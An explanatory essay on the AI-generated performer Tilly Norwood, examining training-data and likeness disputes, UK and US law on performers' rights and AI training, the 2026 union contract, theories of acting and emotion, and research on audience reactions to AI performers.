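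None of this ties Norwood to a particular performance. We can only infer that actors' work helped to make the character, but the inference is strong, because a video generator needs an enormous amount of footage of people, and much of the well-lit footage of people showing emotion comes from film and television. Dominic Lees, who studies the use of AI on screen at the University of Reading, calls training data a "black box" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood stirs outrage in Hollywood*, and says that even a developer cannot tell where a model's output came from. But even if a developer couldn't trace Norwood's smile to particular films, it could still say which films it had copied.

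### Van der Velden's answers

Van der Velden avoided the question of training in her Instagram post of September 2025, but she had answered it that summer when Broadcast International asked her. She said it was up to the technology companies and the rights holders, "who are fighting it out", to decide who pays. She added that when she hires a director, she does not ask whether he has paid for a licence to everything that made him a director.

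The comparison has some merit, because directors and actors do learn from other people's films, and nobody thinks that an actress who has studied Meryl Streep owes Streep a fee. But a director learns by watching a film, while a company that trains a model first copies it, and copyright law regulates copying. The company can also rent the same model to everybody at once, whereas one director can make only so many films.

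In early 2026 she stressed to Priestley that Norwood had not been trained on "any proprietary data". That can only describe what Particle6 itself added, because she then said that the public tools had learned from billions of examples, and she was in no position to know who owned them. Although she left others to argue over the pictures used to train those tools, she insisted in the same interview that copyright protects every picture of Norwood. Anyone could upload one to Veo 3 as a reference, she warned, "but you're using a copyrighted image".

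She gave her fullest answer in July 2026, after Particle6 had announced *Misaligned*. Halliwell (2026) reports in *Creator defends AI ‘actor’ Tilly Norwood after feature film backlash* that she acknowledged knowing little about what the tools had been trained on. She said people simply had to accept that "it's been trained on all of us". She wanted "a strong AI policy" for the future, and said that Particle6 bars its staff from uploading copyrighted content without consent and from referring to copyrighted trademarks in prompts.

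This comes close to conceding the union's factual point, since "all of us" includes actors, van der Velden among them. Particle6's rules are sensible, but they cover only what its staff put into a finished model, not what the developer trained it on. The rules are consistent with her statement to FEED Magazine that the company would need "explicit consent and compensation" before working with a dead star's estate. Particle6 is willing to ask and pay when it can identify the person, but it cannot identify the thousands of people who shaped the model's weights and has no practical way to ask them.

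### The Scottish actor who saw her own face

Briony Monroe, a 28-year-old Scottish actor, believes Particle6 used her face to create Norwood. According to The Laconia Daily Sun, a colleague in the industry contacted her after seeing a picture that promoted the character's launch, and she compared the experience to an episode of *Black Mirror*. She says in STV News' *I believe my face was used to create an AI actress* that she had to sit down when she first saw Norwood. A medieval-themed picture on the character's Instagram page struck her most. She also said that the face changes "in every single clip and picture".

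Particle6 told STV News that Tilly Norwood's resemblance to Monroe was coincidental. Its spokesperson said that Monroe's "likeness, image, voice, or personal data have not been used in any way" and that the company had developed the character from scratch.

If the resemblance is not chance, Monroe's face could have influenced Norwood's in two ways. Someone at Particle6 could have uploaded a photograph of her as a reference. The company is well placed to deny that, since it knows what its staff did. Or pictures of her could have been in the training data of a tool that Particle6 used. If, as van der Velden told Halliwell, the company has little idea what that data contained, it can't rule this out and doesn't know enough to say "in any way".

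Chance is still the most likely explanation for the resemblance. Van der Velden was looking for a pretty, symmetrical young woman who could have come from anywhere in England, and a face that typical will resemble many real women. The changes Monroe noticed also suggest chance, because a face that varies from picture to picture will sometimes resemble a real person's. One striking likeness among dozens of pictures is weaker evidence of copying than a consistent likeness would be. A reference photograph in Particle6's files would overturn this conclusion.

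Equity took up Monroe's case and sought legal advice for her. No lawsuit, settlement or finding has become public since. A claim would be difficult because Britain has no general right to control the use of one's own face. A celebrity can sometimes sue a company for falsely implying an endorsement, but only if they have a reputation to exploit, and Monroe's career was just beginning. ChannelLife Australia notes that a character that evokes an identifiable person could still create liability, depending on the facts and the country.

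Because of this gap, Equity (2026) has asked the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, to introduce "personality rights". According to the Morning Star, delegates at the union's annual conference voted for these rights and for a push to enforce data protection law, which performers can already use.

### Equity's plan for mass data requests

In October 2025 Paul Fleming of Equity announced that the union would help members send "subject access requests" in bulk to AI developers and entertainment companies. Under British data protection law, anyone can use such a request to ask whether an organisation holds personal data about them, and to demand a copy along with any available information about its source. Requests are free, and the organisation normally has a month to reply, or up to three if the request is complicated. A recognisable picture or recording of an actor is personal data, even when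 a studio owns the copyright in it.

An actor can send a data request without showing that she owns a copyright or that the company copied her work, both of which she would have to show in an infringement lawsuit. The answer might also give her the evidence she would need to sue. Thousands of requests at once would take the companies time and money to answer, which gives them a reason to negotiate with the union, as Fleming openly wanted.

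The requests may reveal less than Equity hopes. A developer that copied millions of unlabelled videos can reply that it cannot find one actor among them, and the law does not oblige it to collect more data just to identify her. A company can refuse a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", and one that receives thousands of near-identical letters will be tempted to try to refuse them on that ground. Foreign developers may dispute that British law applies to them. But Particle6 is a London company, and a request from Monroe for any file containing her name or picture would be simple to answer. No reply to such a request has become public.

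### Who owns a film performance

The union's harshest phrase was "stolen performances". In law, copying is not theft, because the owner still has the original. The US Supreme Court drew that distinction in 1985, in *Dowling v. United States*, a case about bootleg Elvis Presley records. If unlicensed training is unlawful at all, lawyers would call it copyright infringement, and only the copyright owner can bring a claim for that.

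In the United States, a studio normally owns its films. Actors sign contracts that either make their performances "works made for hire", which the law treats as the employer's from the start, or transfer any rights the actors might have had. *Garcia v. Google* shows how few rights actors keep. Cindy Lee Garcia accepted about $500 for a small part in what she believed was an adventure film set in ancient Arabia. The filmmaker dubbed over her voice and used five seconds of her performance in *Innocence of Muslims*, an anti-Islamic film whose trailer reached YouTube in 2012. She received death threats and asked the courts to make Google remove the film, arguing that she owned the copyright in her performance.

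In 2015 an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against Garcia. The majority held that a film is a single work, that she had not recorded her performance herself, and that separate rights for every member of a cast would make "Swiss cheese of copyrights". Garcia could point to the five seconds in which she appeared, but an actor whose scenes were used to train a video generator could not point to anything on the screen.

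American actors have a separate right of publicity in many states, which lets them object to commercial use of their name, face or voice. This right would help an actor whom viewers recognised in Norwood, but not one whose mannerisms had been blended with those of many other actors.

British performers are in a stronger position because the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives them rights separate from the producer's copyright, including the right to stop anyone copying a recording of their performance without their consent. A company that copied a British drama to train a model could infringe the cast's rights as well as the broadcaster's. But performers can sign these rights away, and film and television contracts often include such a term, so whether an actor's rights were infringed may depend on their contract. The Act also does not protect styles of acting.

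Equity was threatening to enforce these rights before Norwood existed. Deadline's *UK Actors Union Threatens Court Action To BBC, ITV, Disney & Pact* (2025) reported that February on an open letter in which the union promised to defend members over AI training, "including via the courts if necessary". Fleming went further that summer in an interview with Rodgers, *Equity's Paul W Fleming*, saying of the AI companies, "They have stolen our members' work." He argued that the law provides a way to license performances and that hardly any company was using it, so they must have taken the material without asking. That inference about permission is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that the companies broke British law, which depends on where they did the copying.

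Shannon Sailing of Equity said that Norwood "is made up of performers' work" and that the union was "concerned about where that work has come from", according to mxdwn. Sailing left open whether the performers had given permission, which is closer to what the evidence supports than SAG-AFTRA's claim that they had not.

### The court cases on AI training

Two federal judges in California issued the best-known American rulings on AI training within days of each other in June 2025. Both had to decide whether using books to train chatbots was fair use, the rule that permits some copying without a licence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had produced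 too little evidence of harm, but warned that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

The two judges disagreed about much the same comparison van der Velden makes with her directors. Alsup thought that authors who complained about competition from a trained model might as well complain about schools that teach children to write. Chhabria replied that a schoolchild cannot produce countless competing works for anyone who asks. Chhabria's reasoning suits the union better, since its complaint is that software trained on actors will compete with them. Even under his reasoning, though, the claim would belong to whoever owns the films.

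A third ruling, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, had gone against the AI company in February 2025. Ross had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material, and the judge found that this was not fair use. All three decisions came from trial courts, whose rulings do not bind other judges, and none involved film.

Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed that September. According to DIGIT, the Writers Guild of America had demanded that the studios take legal action against companies that trained on its members' work. The studios' complaints focus on famous characters that Midjourney would draw on request, such as Darth Vader, which is a much easier case to make than one over an original face like Norwood's. If the studios win damages, copyright law will not require them to share the money with the cast.

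In the main British case, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, and mostly lost. Getty dropped its central claim, about training, during the trial because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected its fallback argument that the model was itself an illegal copy, finding that the weights do not store Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow point about its trade marks, and later got permission to appeal the ruling on the model. British actors suing over the training of Veo or Seedance would face the same obstacle Getty did if the developers did their copying abroad.

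In 2025 the British government favoured an exception that would have let AI developers train on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. Fleming told Rodgers the exception would "legalise that theft". Ministers later moved away from that option.

### What the 2026 contract says about training

A union can bargain for protections that copyright law does not give its members. The 2023 contract did not secure such protection against AI training, and Rodgers notes that critics faulted it for failing to stop producers from using performances this way. The 2026 contract adds a limited protection. According to the Association of Talent Agents' summary, a producer that licenses performances for AI training must notify SAG-AFTRA in writing. If the union asks, the producer must also meet with it to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any".

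The duty applies only when all of these conditions hold:

- The producer made the footage or soundtrack under the union's film or television contract.
- The licence goes to an outside company. A studio that trains a model itself, or lets a sister company do it, owes no notice under this clause.
- The producer receives compensation for the licence.
- The purpose is to train a generative AI system that is commercially available to the public. A private tool for one studio's own films would fall outside.

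Even then, the union cannot veto the licence, and the licence does not need the actors' consent. The clause sets no payment, and the union may have to keep what it learns confidential. This is far weaker than the rule for a digital replica, where the producer generally needs the performer's agreement. Particle6 makes the same distinction, with consent needed from a person viewers can recognise but not from the many who only helped to train the software.

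Under a deal between Disney and OpenAI announced in December 2025, users of OpenAI's video generator Sora would be able to make clips featuring more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*, according to BroadwayWorld (2025). Cathy Sweet, Equity's head of TV and film, objected that the recorded material Disney was selling on came from creative workers' professional labour. Had the American clause been in force, a licence to generate characters would not have required Disney to notify the union unless it also let OpenAI train on the performances.

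The screenwriters put more weight on information in their 2026 contract. The law firm Jackson Lewis says the agreement emphasises transparency, notice and the ability to monitor how companies use generative AI. Notice could help actors even without a veto, because their union would learn which studios were selling performances and could ask for a share in the next negotiation.

None of this applies to the training that SAG-AFTRA complained about in 2025. A developer that copies films from the internet doesn't sign a licence, so producers have nothing to report. The clause also took effect on 1 July 2026, more than a year after van der Velden asked ChatGPT to give Tilly Norwood freckles.

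## Whether a performance needs life experience and emotion

SAG-AFTRA objected that Tilly Norwood has "no life experience to draw from" and "no emotion", and left readers to complete the argument for themselves. In full, it goes roughly like this:

- Good acting draws on what the actor has lived through and felt.
- Tilly Norwood has lived through nothing and feels nothing.
- What Norwood does on screen is therefore not acting, or is worth less than a human performance.

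The union's claim that Norwood has no life experience needs a small correction. Hamlet has no life experience either, because he is a character; the actor who plays him supplies it. The fair comparison is between that actor and whatever performs Norwood, which is software in the generated scenes. Some philosophers take seriously the possibility that chatbots have experiences, but hardly anyone argues this about video generators, so the union can safely make its claim about those scenes. The claim is false for the scenes that van der Velden acts herself, because she is a 40-year-old woman who has worked as an actress.

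One sentence earlier, the union had said that the program learned from "countless professional performers", which also complicates its argument. If good actors draw on their lives, recordings of them show the outward results of many lives, and the program learned from those recordings. The union could rightly reply that footage of grief isn't grief, but the program still draws indirectly on the actors' experience. Whether that is enough depends on how acting works.

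### What actors draw on

The union's view that performers need experience "to draw from" has a long history in the theatre. Konstantin Stanislavski, who co-founded the Moscow Art Theatre in 1898, wanted actors to live through a role afresh at each performance instead of repeating its outward signs. One of his techniques was "emotion memory", in which an actor playing grief, for example, recalls a loss of their own and concentrates on its sights and sounds until some of the feeling returns. Lee Strasberg put this technique at the centre of the American Method, which he taught for three decades at the Actors Studio in New York.

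Even in this tradition, actors need less experience than the phrase "life experience" suggests. Richard Boleslavsky, who brought Stanislavski's teaching to New York in the 1920s, suggested that an actor playing a murderer could remember hunting a mosquito. Stanislavski also told actors to ask what they would do *if* they were in the character's situation, which relies more on imagination than on memory. In later life he began with physical actions and let the feeling follow. Stella Adler worked with him in Paris in 1934 and came home convinced that Strasberg relied too much on memory. Sanford Meisner built his exercises on listening to the other actor. None of these teachers thought that something without a life could act, but they had no reason to consider it.

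The French philosopher Denis Diderot took the opposite side in *Paradox of the Actor*, a dialogue he worked on in the 1770s. He argued that great actors do not feel what they show. He thought that actors who rely on real feeling would be superb on the first night and worn out by the third, while the best actors are consistent because they have studied the outward signs of passion and can reproduce them at will. He described the English star David Garrick putting his head between two doors and running through a series of expressions, from wild joy to despair, in a few seconds, too little time to have felt them all. Diderot also told of a married couple who detested each other and played a love scene to constant applause while muttering insults between the lines.

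Later evidence partly supports each side. In the 1880s the critic William Archer sent actors a questionnaire, and many told him they cried real tears on stage. A century later the Dutch psychologist Elly Konijn questioned several hundred professional actors, who mostly reported feeling the tension and challenge of performing, and much less often their character's grief or disgust. Some good actors evidently feel the part, but many don't, so a lack of emotion can't be a general objection to a performance.

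The objection that Norwood has "no life experience" is harder to dismiss on Diderot's theory than the objection about emotion. His ideal actor is unemotional on stage but has spent years watching people, and uses what he has seen to build a model of the character, which he then copies. Training a video generator on millions of clips may count as something like this watching. But Diderot thought an actor also needs judgement. On his theory, the software has the skill of reproducing signs of feeling, but van der Velden supplies the judgement when she decides which takes are good.

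Brodesser-Akner asked the conversational version of Norwood whether it calls on absorbed experiences in a scene or just makes the faces it is told to make, and it answered, "Both, obviously". It also said Meisner was useful because he "forces people to actually listen". The next day it described acting as "arranged sincerity with good timing", which Diderot might have accepted, and said it was made of scripts, interviews and voice work, "all that lovely stolen furniture from culture". These answers come from ChatGPT, so they don't show how other software produces Norwood's generated scenes.

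### How much the viewer supplies

Some of the emotion in a film performance comes from the editing and the audience. The best-known demonstration is by the Soviet film-maker Lev Kuleshov, from around 1920. According to his pupil Vsevolod Pudovkin, Kuleshov paired the same shot of the actor Ivan Mosjoukine, with a blank expression, with shots of a bowl of soup, a dead woman in a coffin and a little girl playing with a toy bear. Viewers praised Mosjoukine's acting. They saw him brooding over the soup, grieving for the woman and smiling at the child.

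The footage is lost, and Kuleshov and Pudovkin remembered the shots differently. Stephen Prince and Wayne Hensley restaged Kuleshov's experiment in 1992 and did not find the effect. Daniel Barratt and colleagues found an effect in 2016, with 36 viewers and a larger set of faces, although it was less dramatic than in the legend.

Viewers also seem to see emotion in neutral AI-generated faces. Hareli and David (2026), in *Creating and validating photorealistic AI-generated facial expression stimuli for emotion research*, asked people to rate generated faces on scales from 0 to 6. The faces meant to be neutral scored highest on neutrality, but they also averaged 2.7 for sadness and 2.1 for happiness. If an editor cut from such a face to a coffin, viewers would probably see some grief in the face.

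Mosjoukine was a famous actor, but Kuleshov's shot of him didn't use his life experience, so a silent close-up of Norwood could work just as well. The technique helps less in a long conversation, where viewers watch each person react to what the other has just said. Meisner's exercises train actors to react this way.

Audiences also respond to figures that plainly feel nothing. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. All but one described the shapes as living beings, and many told a story of a bully and a pair of lovers. In *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs* (1937), people in the audience wept as the dwarfs cried silently around Snow White's bier. Frank Thomas, who animated the scene, had the life experience that the dwarfs lacked.

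An article from the University of Melbourne argues that Norwood, by contrast, "has no human behind her performance". That is too sweeping, but people do contribute less to a prompted scene. Thomas had to decide how long a dwarf waits before he wipes his eyes, whereas someone who types "she wipes her eyes" leaves that timing to the software and can only accept or reject the result.

The people working around a synthetic performer still supply a good deal of the life experience and emotion. Writers decide why the character is crying, a director chooses the take, and an editor chooses when to cut away. If a film has experienced people in those jobs, the union's objection applies mainly to the small choices within a shot, such as a glance or a pause, which actors would say are most of their job.

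A digital character can fail even with human experience behind it. USC's *AI Actors Enter Hollywood* discusses Aki Ross, the computer-generated heroine of *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within* (2001), whose film and studio "crashed badly". The actress Ming-Na Wen voiced Ross, and motion capture helped produce the character's movements.

### Directing a breakup

Brodesser-Akner tested the generated Norwood by asking for the breakup scene, and got four versions in four seconds. Van der Velden had told her that art is anything that makes us feel something, and by that standard Brodesser-Akner judged Norwood "wobbly". She felt no actual emotion while watching, "other than some emptiness and a little bit of dread". Van der Velden's own acting in *Miss Holland*, a comedy series in which she cornered real strangers, made Brodesser-Akner laugh and was the most compelling art she came across in her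 reporting.

This was the reaction of one viewer, who knew what she was watching and gave only one instruction. The scene had no story, so she had no reason to care about the breakup. A human actor given the word "breakup" and four seconds to prepare would probably not have moved her much either.

She also conceded that AI acting had improved "by magnitudes" in a year and that it was only a matter of time before Norwood gave something like a real performance. If she is right, the lack of emotion can't be what made the four breakups mediocre, because nobody expects the better software to have feelings.

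She ended up with a different objection. She had once told Bradley Cooper, while interviewing him, that people touched by a film want to know who recognised their wounds. "The art is the person," she concluded. Leo Tolstoy argued something similar in *What Is Art?* (1898). He thought art happens when someone passes on a feeling they have lived through and other people come to feel it too. On that view, a generated breakup scene could be flawless and still fail as art, because nobody who had lived through the feeling was passing it on.

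This is the strongest form of the union's argument, because no improvement in the software could refute it. Sean Astin, the union's president, emailed Brodesser-Akner a shorter version, writing that a synthetic will never take the place of a human actor "because it is not a human actor". His version is circular, whereas Tolstoy at least gives a reason why being human should matter.

But Tolstoy's theory doesn't fit acting well. If Diderot was right about even a few great actors, audiences have been catching feelings that the performers themselves didn't have. Those feelings may have been the playwright's. A film with an AI-generated lead could still pass on the feelings of the people who wrote and directed it.

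### Experiments on emotion in AI faces and voices

Researchers have tested parts of the question, mostly with still faces and single spoken sentences. People usually recognise the emotion that a generated face or voice is meant to show.

Hareli and David generated the faces for their research with a version of Flux, a model that van der Velden also used for her first sketch. They ran three studies, with 606, 736 and 731 Americans, each of whom saw a single picture. In the last study, the sad faces averaged 5.1 out of 6 for sadness, the happy ones 4.6 for happiness and the angry ones 4.3 for anger. Participants also rated how authentic, or genuinely felt, the expression looked. Happy, neutral and sad faces scored above the midpoint of the scale, while angry faces averaged 2.9, which was not clearly above or below it. Hareli and David point out that posed photographs of real people rank in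 much the same order, with happiness looking most genuine and anger least.

So generated faces can look sincerely happy without any feeling behind them, but making them look that way took people a lot of work. Written prompts alone gave inconsistent expressions, so the researchers trained the model further on photographs of real people posing each emotion. They then adjusted the faces by hand until a computer program identified the intended emotion with at least 95% confidence. The sincerity that viewers saw was partly a copy of human posing, which is roughly what Diderot thought actors did.

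Generated voices convey emotion slightly less clearly than human ones. Fan and Liu, in *When Machines Speak with Feeling* (2025), played Mandarin sentences to 38 listeners, who identified the emotion in 80% of the human recordings and 73% of the AI ones. The gap was widest for sadness, at 82% against 70%. The AI clips sounded just as intense as the human ones but less natural, apparently in part because they lacked the tiny irregularities of pitch and loudness in a human voice. Engineers can work on this flaw in the sound without giving the software life experience.

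*A barrier or a booster?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for happiness, sadness and anger, though not clearly for fear, among only 17 listeners. A broadcasting student recorded every sentence with feeling, and software converted the recordings into another voice. The conversion lost some of the emotion, although the speaker had plenty of life experience. So a gap between human and AI voices does not by itself show that life experience was missing.

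The most awkward result for the union comes from Askable Labs, a commercial research company. It took emotional passages from its recorded interviews, such as stories of frustration or excitement, and had nine AI voices read the same words. According to *AI voices beat humans on emotion in Askable benchmark* (Mitchell, 2026), 300 people made nearly 4,500 comparisons without knowing which voice was which. MediaPost reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Voice came first with a rating of 1,101, ahead of the human recordings at 1,045. With that gap, listeners would pick the Google voice over the human recordings about 58 times in 100.

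The people in those interviews were talking about their own lives, so they had the experience that the software lacked, but they still came second. However, they weren't actors, and ordinary people are often bad at sounding the way they feel. The recordings' sound quality may also have counted against them. A trained actor reading the same passages would have been a fairer comparison.

Listeners may also misjudge what a human sounds like. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of fake voices in phone scams, reports that people often took expressive AI clips for human speech and restrained human speakers for machines. Listeners could make the same mistake about an actor who underplays a scene.

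Video is closer to film acting, but the evidence on it is more limited. Becker, Conduit and colleagues (2024), in *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?*, found that people perceived emotions similarly in deepfake and real videos. Deepfakes usually copy a real person's movements, so this result is more relevant to the version of Norwood that van der Velden acts than to the one generated from prompts. For prompted video, *EmoTrace-Bench* (2026) tested twelve models and found that producing an emotion, controlling its strength and showing it through particular cues are separate abilities. A director who asks for slightly less sadness, shown only in the hands, needs all three at once.

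### What changes when people know

Nearly everyone who watches Norwood knows that the character is artificial, and that knowledge itself affects how they respond. In a second experiment, Fan and Liu told some of their 53 listeners that every voice was human and the rest that every voice was AI, although both groups heard a mixture. Those who believed the voices were human reported about 1.25 points more empathy on a seven-point scale. Their empathy depended partly on who they thought was speaking, as Tolstoy would have expected.

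Experiments have produced mixed results on how deeply believing a face is fake affects people's emotional response to it. Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake smiles matter less*, showed 30 people photographs of real faces and told them that some were fake. When people thought a smile was fake, it looked less positive to them and their early brain response to it was weaker. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, showed another 30 people real and generated faces with true labels, false labels or no labels. The labels changed how people's eyes moved over a face, but a later brain signal that tracks emotional engagement stayed the same regardless of the label or whether the face was real. Many of the generated faces came from plain prompts such as "photo of a woman", so there may have been little emotion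 for a label to weaken.

Only one of these experiments used a live performance. Bruen and Jeon (2025), in *What's Behind the Magic?*, staged a dance piece with and without generative AI for 39 people and told them, either before or after they filled in a survey, how it was made. People saw more artistic merit in the AI version when they did not yet know about the AI. This suggests that audiences care where a performance comes from, as the union assumes, but can't reliably see the difference for themselves.

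Ratings may also fail to capture what an audience feels. *What Listeners Feel vs. What They Say*, a study from the MIT Media Lab, found that music by human composers was better at producing the intended emotion, even when listeners said they preferred the AI music. If the same holds for acting, viewers could call a generated performance good and still feel less than they would watching a human actor. None of these experiments tested the union's argument directly by comparing a trained actor with a generated one in a full dramatic scene.

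### A heroine without a childhood

*Misaligned* avoids part of the problem by giving its heroine no lived experience. A character who knows only other people's childhoods can plausibly sound slightly off when she talks about childhood. That makes Norwood a sensible choice for the role, though the same reasoning would not apply to the role of a widowed farmer.

A script can explain why a character feels nothing, but it cannot make her later feelings convincing. As the story goes on, the heroine develops desires and then feels ashamed, and the audience has to believe in her shame. IBM expects the film to mix generated scenes with ones that a person acts through motion capture. This is a guess, but if it is right, the later scenes would be the obvious ones for a person to act.

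The story has some real experience behind it. By the spring of 2026 van der Velden had hired comedy writers to develop a "dramatic comedy" about Tilly living through the world's hatred, probably the project that became *Misaligned*. She had received death threats herself, and she showed Brodesser-Akner messages that described violence against her body. The film's makers could therefore draw on experience, rather than training data, to portray being hated by strangers.

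## Whether audiences want to watch AI performers

SAG-AFTRA cited no data when it said that audiences "aren't interested" in computer-generated content cut off from human experience. Audiences have paid to watch computer-generated characters since *Toy Story* in 1995, so the claim depends mostly on the words about human experience. Van der Velden made roughly the opposite claim, also without citing data. She wrote in a LinkedIn comment, quoted in Hollywood Life's *Who — or What — Is Tilly Norwood?*, that audiences "care about the story" and "not whether the star has a pulse".

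Both claims are a little awkward for the people who made them. If viewers cared only about the story, van der Velden would gain little by giving a character a name and a website and aiming to make her the next Scarlett Johansson. The union would also have less reason to fear AI performers if viewers had no interest in them, except as competition for small parts that don't draw audiences.

The evidence is mixed. Most people tell pollsters they dislike the idea of AI actors. People also tend to rate something slightly lower when researchers tell them AI made it. The few studies and figures on what people actually watch or pay for are too limited to show which side is right.

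### What people say they want

The poll closest to the union's claim is YouGov's *Would you be more or less likely to watch a live‑action movie* (2025). On 8 October 2025 the company asked 5,382 adults in Great Britain whether knowing that "an AI-generated actor instead of a human actor" played one of the characters would make them more or less likely to watch. Sixty per cent said less likely, including 44% who said much less likely.

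Americans were somewhat less hostile, though they were asked a milder question. YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025) asked 1,106 adult citizens between 2 and 5 October whether "an AI-generated character" in a live-action film would change their interest in watching it. Interest would fall for 53%, rise for 6% and stay the same for 26%, while the rest were unsure. The gap between the countries may come from the wording, since an AI-generated character could be non-human, such as a dragon, and the question did not mention a human actor losing the part.

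YouGov ran both polls within nine days after the union's statement, while Norwood was getting heavy news coverage. The polls support what the union said, but they came too late to be what it had "seen", and they may have measured public anger near its peak.

The American poll also asked which uses of AI in filmmaking are acceptable. Four of the answers bear on Norwood:

| Use of AI | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
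|---|---|---|
| Generating visual effects | 61% | 21% |
| Generating all of the visuals and sound from a human-written script | 33% | 42% |
| Having an AI character play a role normally played by a human | 18% | 65% |
| Replacing all actors with AI-generated characters | 11% | 75% |

A film with entirely AI-generated visuals and sound would have no human actors on screen, so it would be much the same as one in which AI characters had replaced the whole cast. Yet 75% objected to the film when the question mentioned replacing actors, and only 42% when it mentioned a human-written script. Particle6 talks about the writers, directors and editors of *Misaligned*, while the union talks about replacement, so each has picked the description that polls better for its side.

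Other surveys, though worded differently, give similar results, with about three people in five objecting. Gallup found that 62% of American adults consider AI-made people or voices in advertisements unacceptable even when the business discloses them. Béchard and Kreiman, in *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, asked 150 Americans to name a favourite work of art and then imagine that AI had made it with no humans involved, "not even real actors in films". About 62% said they would like it less, and 32% said their feelings would not change.

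YouGov surveyed 2,012 British adults about AI actors in advertising on 6 and 7 July 2026, coincidentally the day Particle6 announced *Misaligned* and the day after. According to YouGov's *Half of Britons have seen AI-generated actors in ads* (2026), 69% had seen such advertisements online. Of those, 76% disliked the AI actors and 68% found them less convincing than human ones. These people were at least judging something they had watched, but they could only report the AI actors they had noticed, which were probably the worse ones. Stat Significant's *How Much AI Will Audiences Accept in Music and Movies?* points out that people can't object to an AI actor they take for a human.

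In the same poll, 38% thought AI actors were acceptable for entertainment or storytelling, and 44% thought they were as background characters. Similarly, nearly 40% of fans in Deloitte's 2026 survey of media habits said they would accept AI-created entertainment if it was clearly labelled.

Young adults are an unlikely audience for Norwood. In the American YouGov poll, 76% of people aged 18 to 29 objected to an AI character in a human role, against 56% of those aged 30 to 44. Teenagers may be different. Luminate's *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (2026) reports that Americans aged 13 to 17 were on balance more interested in films, shows and music made with AI. On AI-scripted films and television, the gap between them and people aged 18 to 24 was 58 points. Those questions covered scripts rather than actors, and teenagers' tastes change, but the union can't assume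 that each new generation will share its view.

Luminate found in April that Americans were most uncomfortable with AI when it replaced actors, whether with digital replicas or with synthetic performers. Luminate's *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026) also reports that people comfortable with AI in animation outnumbered those uncomfortable with it by 7 points. This gives van der Velden a commercial reason to call Norwood a cartoon, though it is hard to convince audiences of that when she has realistic details such as pores.

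The National Research Group, which does audience research for film studios, asked Americans to predict how good AI actors will become. TheWrap, which collaborated on the survey, reported in 2026 that 56% thought AI actors would never be as good as human actors, while 7% thought they already were. Most of the 56% must have seen very little AI acting, so they were probably relying more on their idea of what acting is than on any performance. When the researchers asked how the use of AI would affect interest in various kinds of content, the largest group tended to say it would make no difference.

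### Ratings when only the label changes

Polls ask people to imagine an AI performance. In an experiment, researchers can instead give everyone the same piece of work, tell only some of them that AI made it, and compare the ratings, so that any difference comes from the label. Most of these experiments have used short stories, and none seems to have used a full dramatic scene with an AI actor.

The largest body of evidence is *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, which reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. People rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI model had written or helped write it. Particle.news' *Studies Find AI Matches Average Creativity but Trails Top Humans* puts the average drop at 6.2%, which would take a story from 7 out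 of 10 to about 6.6. Justin Berg, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan's Ross business school that he was most surprised by how "sticky" the penalty was. The experiments ran from March 2023 to June 2024, so they predate much of the public's experience with AI.

One result is bad news for Particle6, which calls *Misaligned* a "hybrid" production. In three of the experiments, the researchers told participants that a person had written the story using AI as a tool. According to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, participants judged it just as harshly as when they were told AI had written it alone. They might judge a film less harshly, because a crew with a director, writers and editors is a more visible human presence than a single author.

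In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found no reliable penalty for labelling a story as AI-written. They had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, write two stories of about 200 words and showed each of 254 Americans one of them, labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written, or with no author line. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average score was 4.72 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label. This gap of about 4% is close to the drop in the larger project, but the study was too small to tell an effect of that size from chance. Stories with no author line scored lowest, at 4.37, so there may have been no penalty at all.

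Readers guessed that the story labeled as human-written had taken 148 minutes to write and the one labeled as AI-written 6 minutes. Readers who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more. This might explain why Particle6 keeps mentioning its 2,000 attempts at Norwood and the "substantial amounts of human craft" in its films. But people may assume that a story they liked took a long time to write, in which case advertising the effort won't help.

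People also seem to link quality with human work when they haven't been told who made something. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people who love a piece of AI-generated art think a human made it. A viewer who was moved by Norwood without knowing the character was AI-generated would probably assume that a woman had played the part.

Two studies have come closer to film, and neither found a penalty for using AI. In *The reel deal?*, Crosby and McKenzie (2025) had 500 Americans read AI-generated film pitches, each with a synopsis, a director and a cast, and told half of them that AI had generated the pitches. Both groups expected to enjoy the films about equally and were about equally likely to watch them. Participants were judging little except the story, and Crosby and McKenzie note that the pitches implied human directors and actors. The study therefore shows that people will accept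 a computer-generated story when they expect a human star, so it supports van der Velden less than it first appears to.

The other study, by the research company MediaScience, tested four ways of labelling AI-made video advertisements. TV Tech's *Study* reports no decline in any measure of performance. ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* adds that 900 Americans took part and that MediaScience ran the research with MediaPet, its own AI video platform. The company therefore had an interest in the result. It is also easier for an advertisement to succeed than a film, because an advertisement can work if viewers remember the brand, even if they don't believe in the people on screen.

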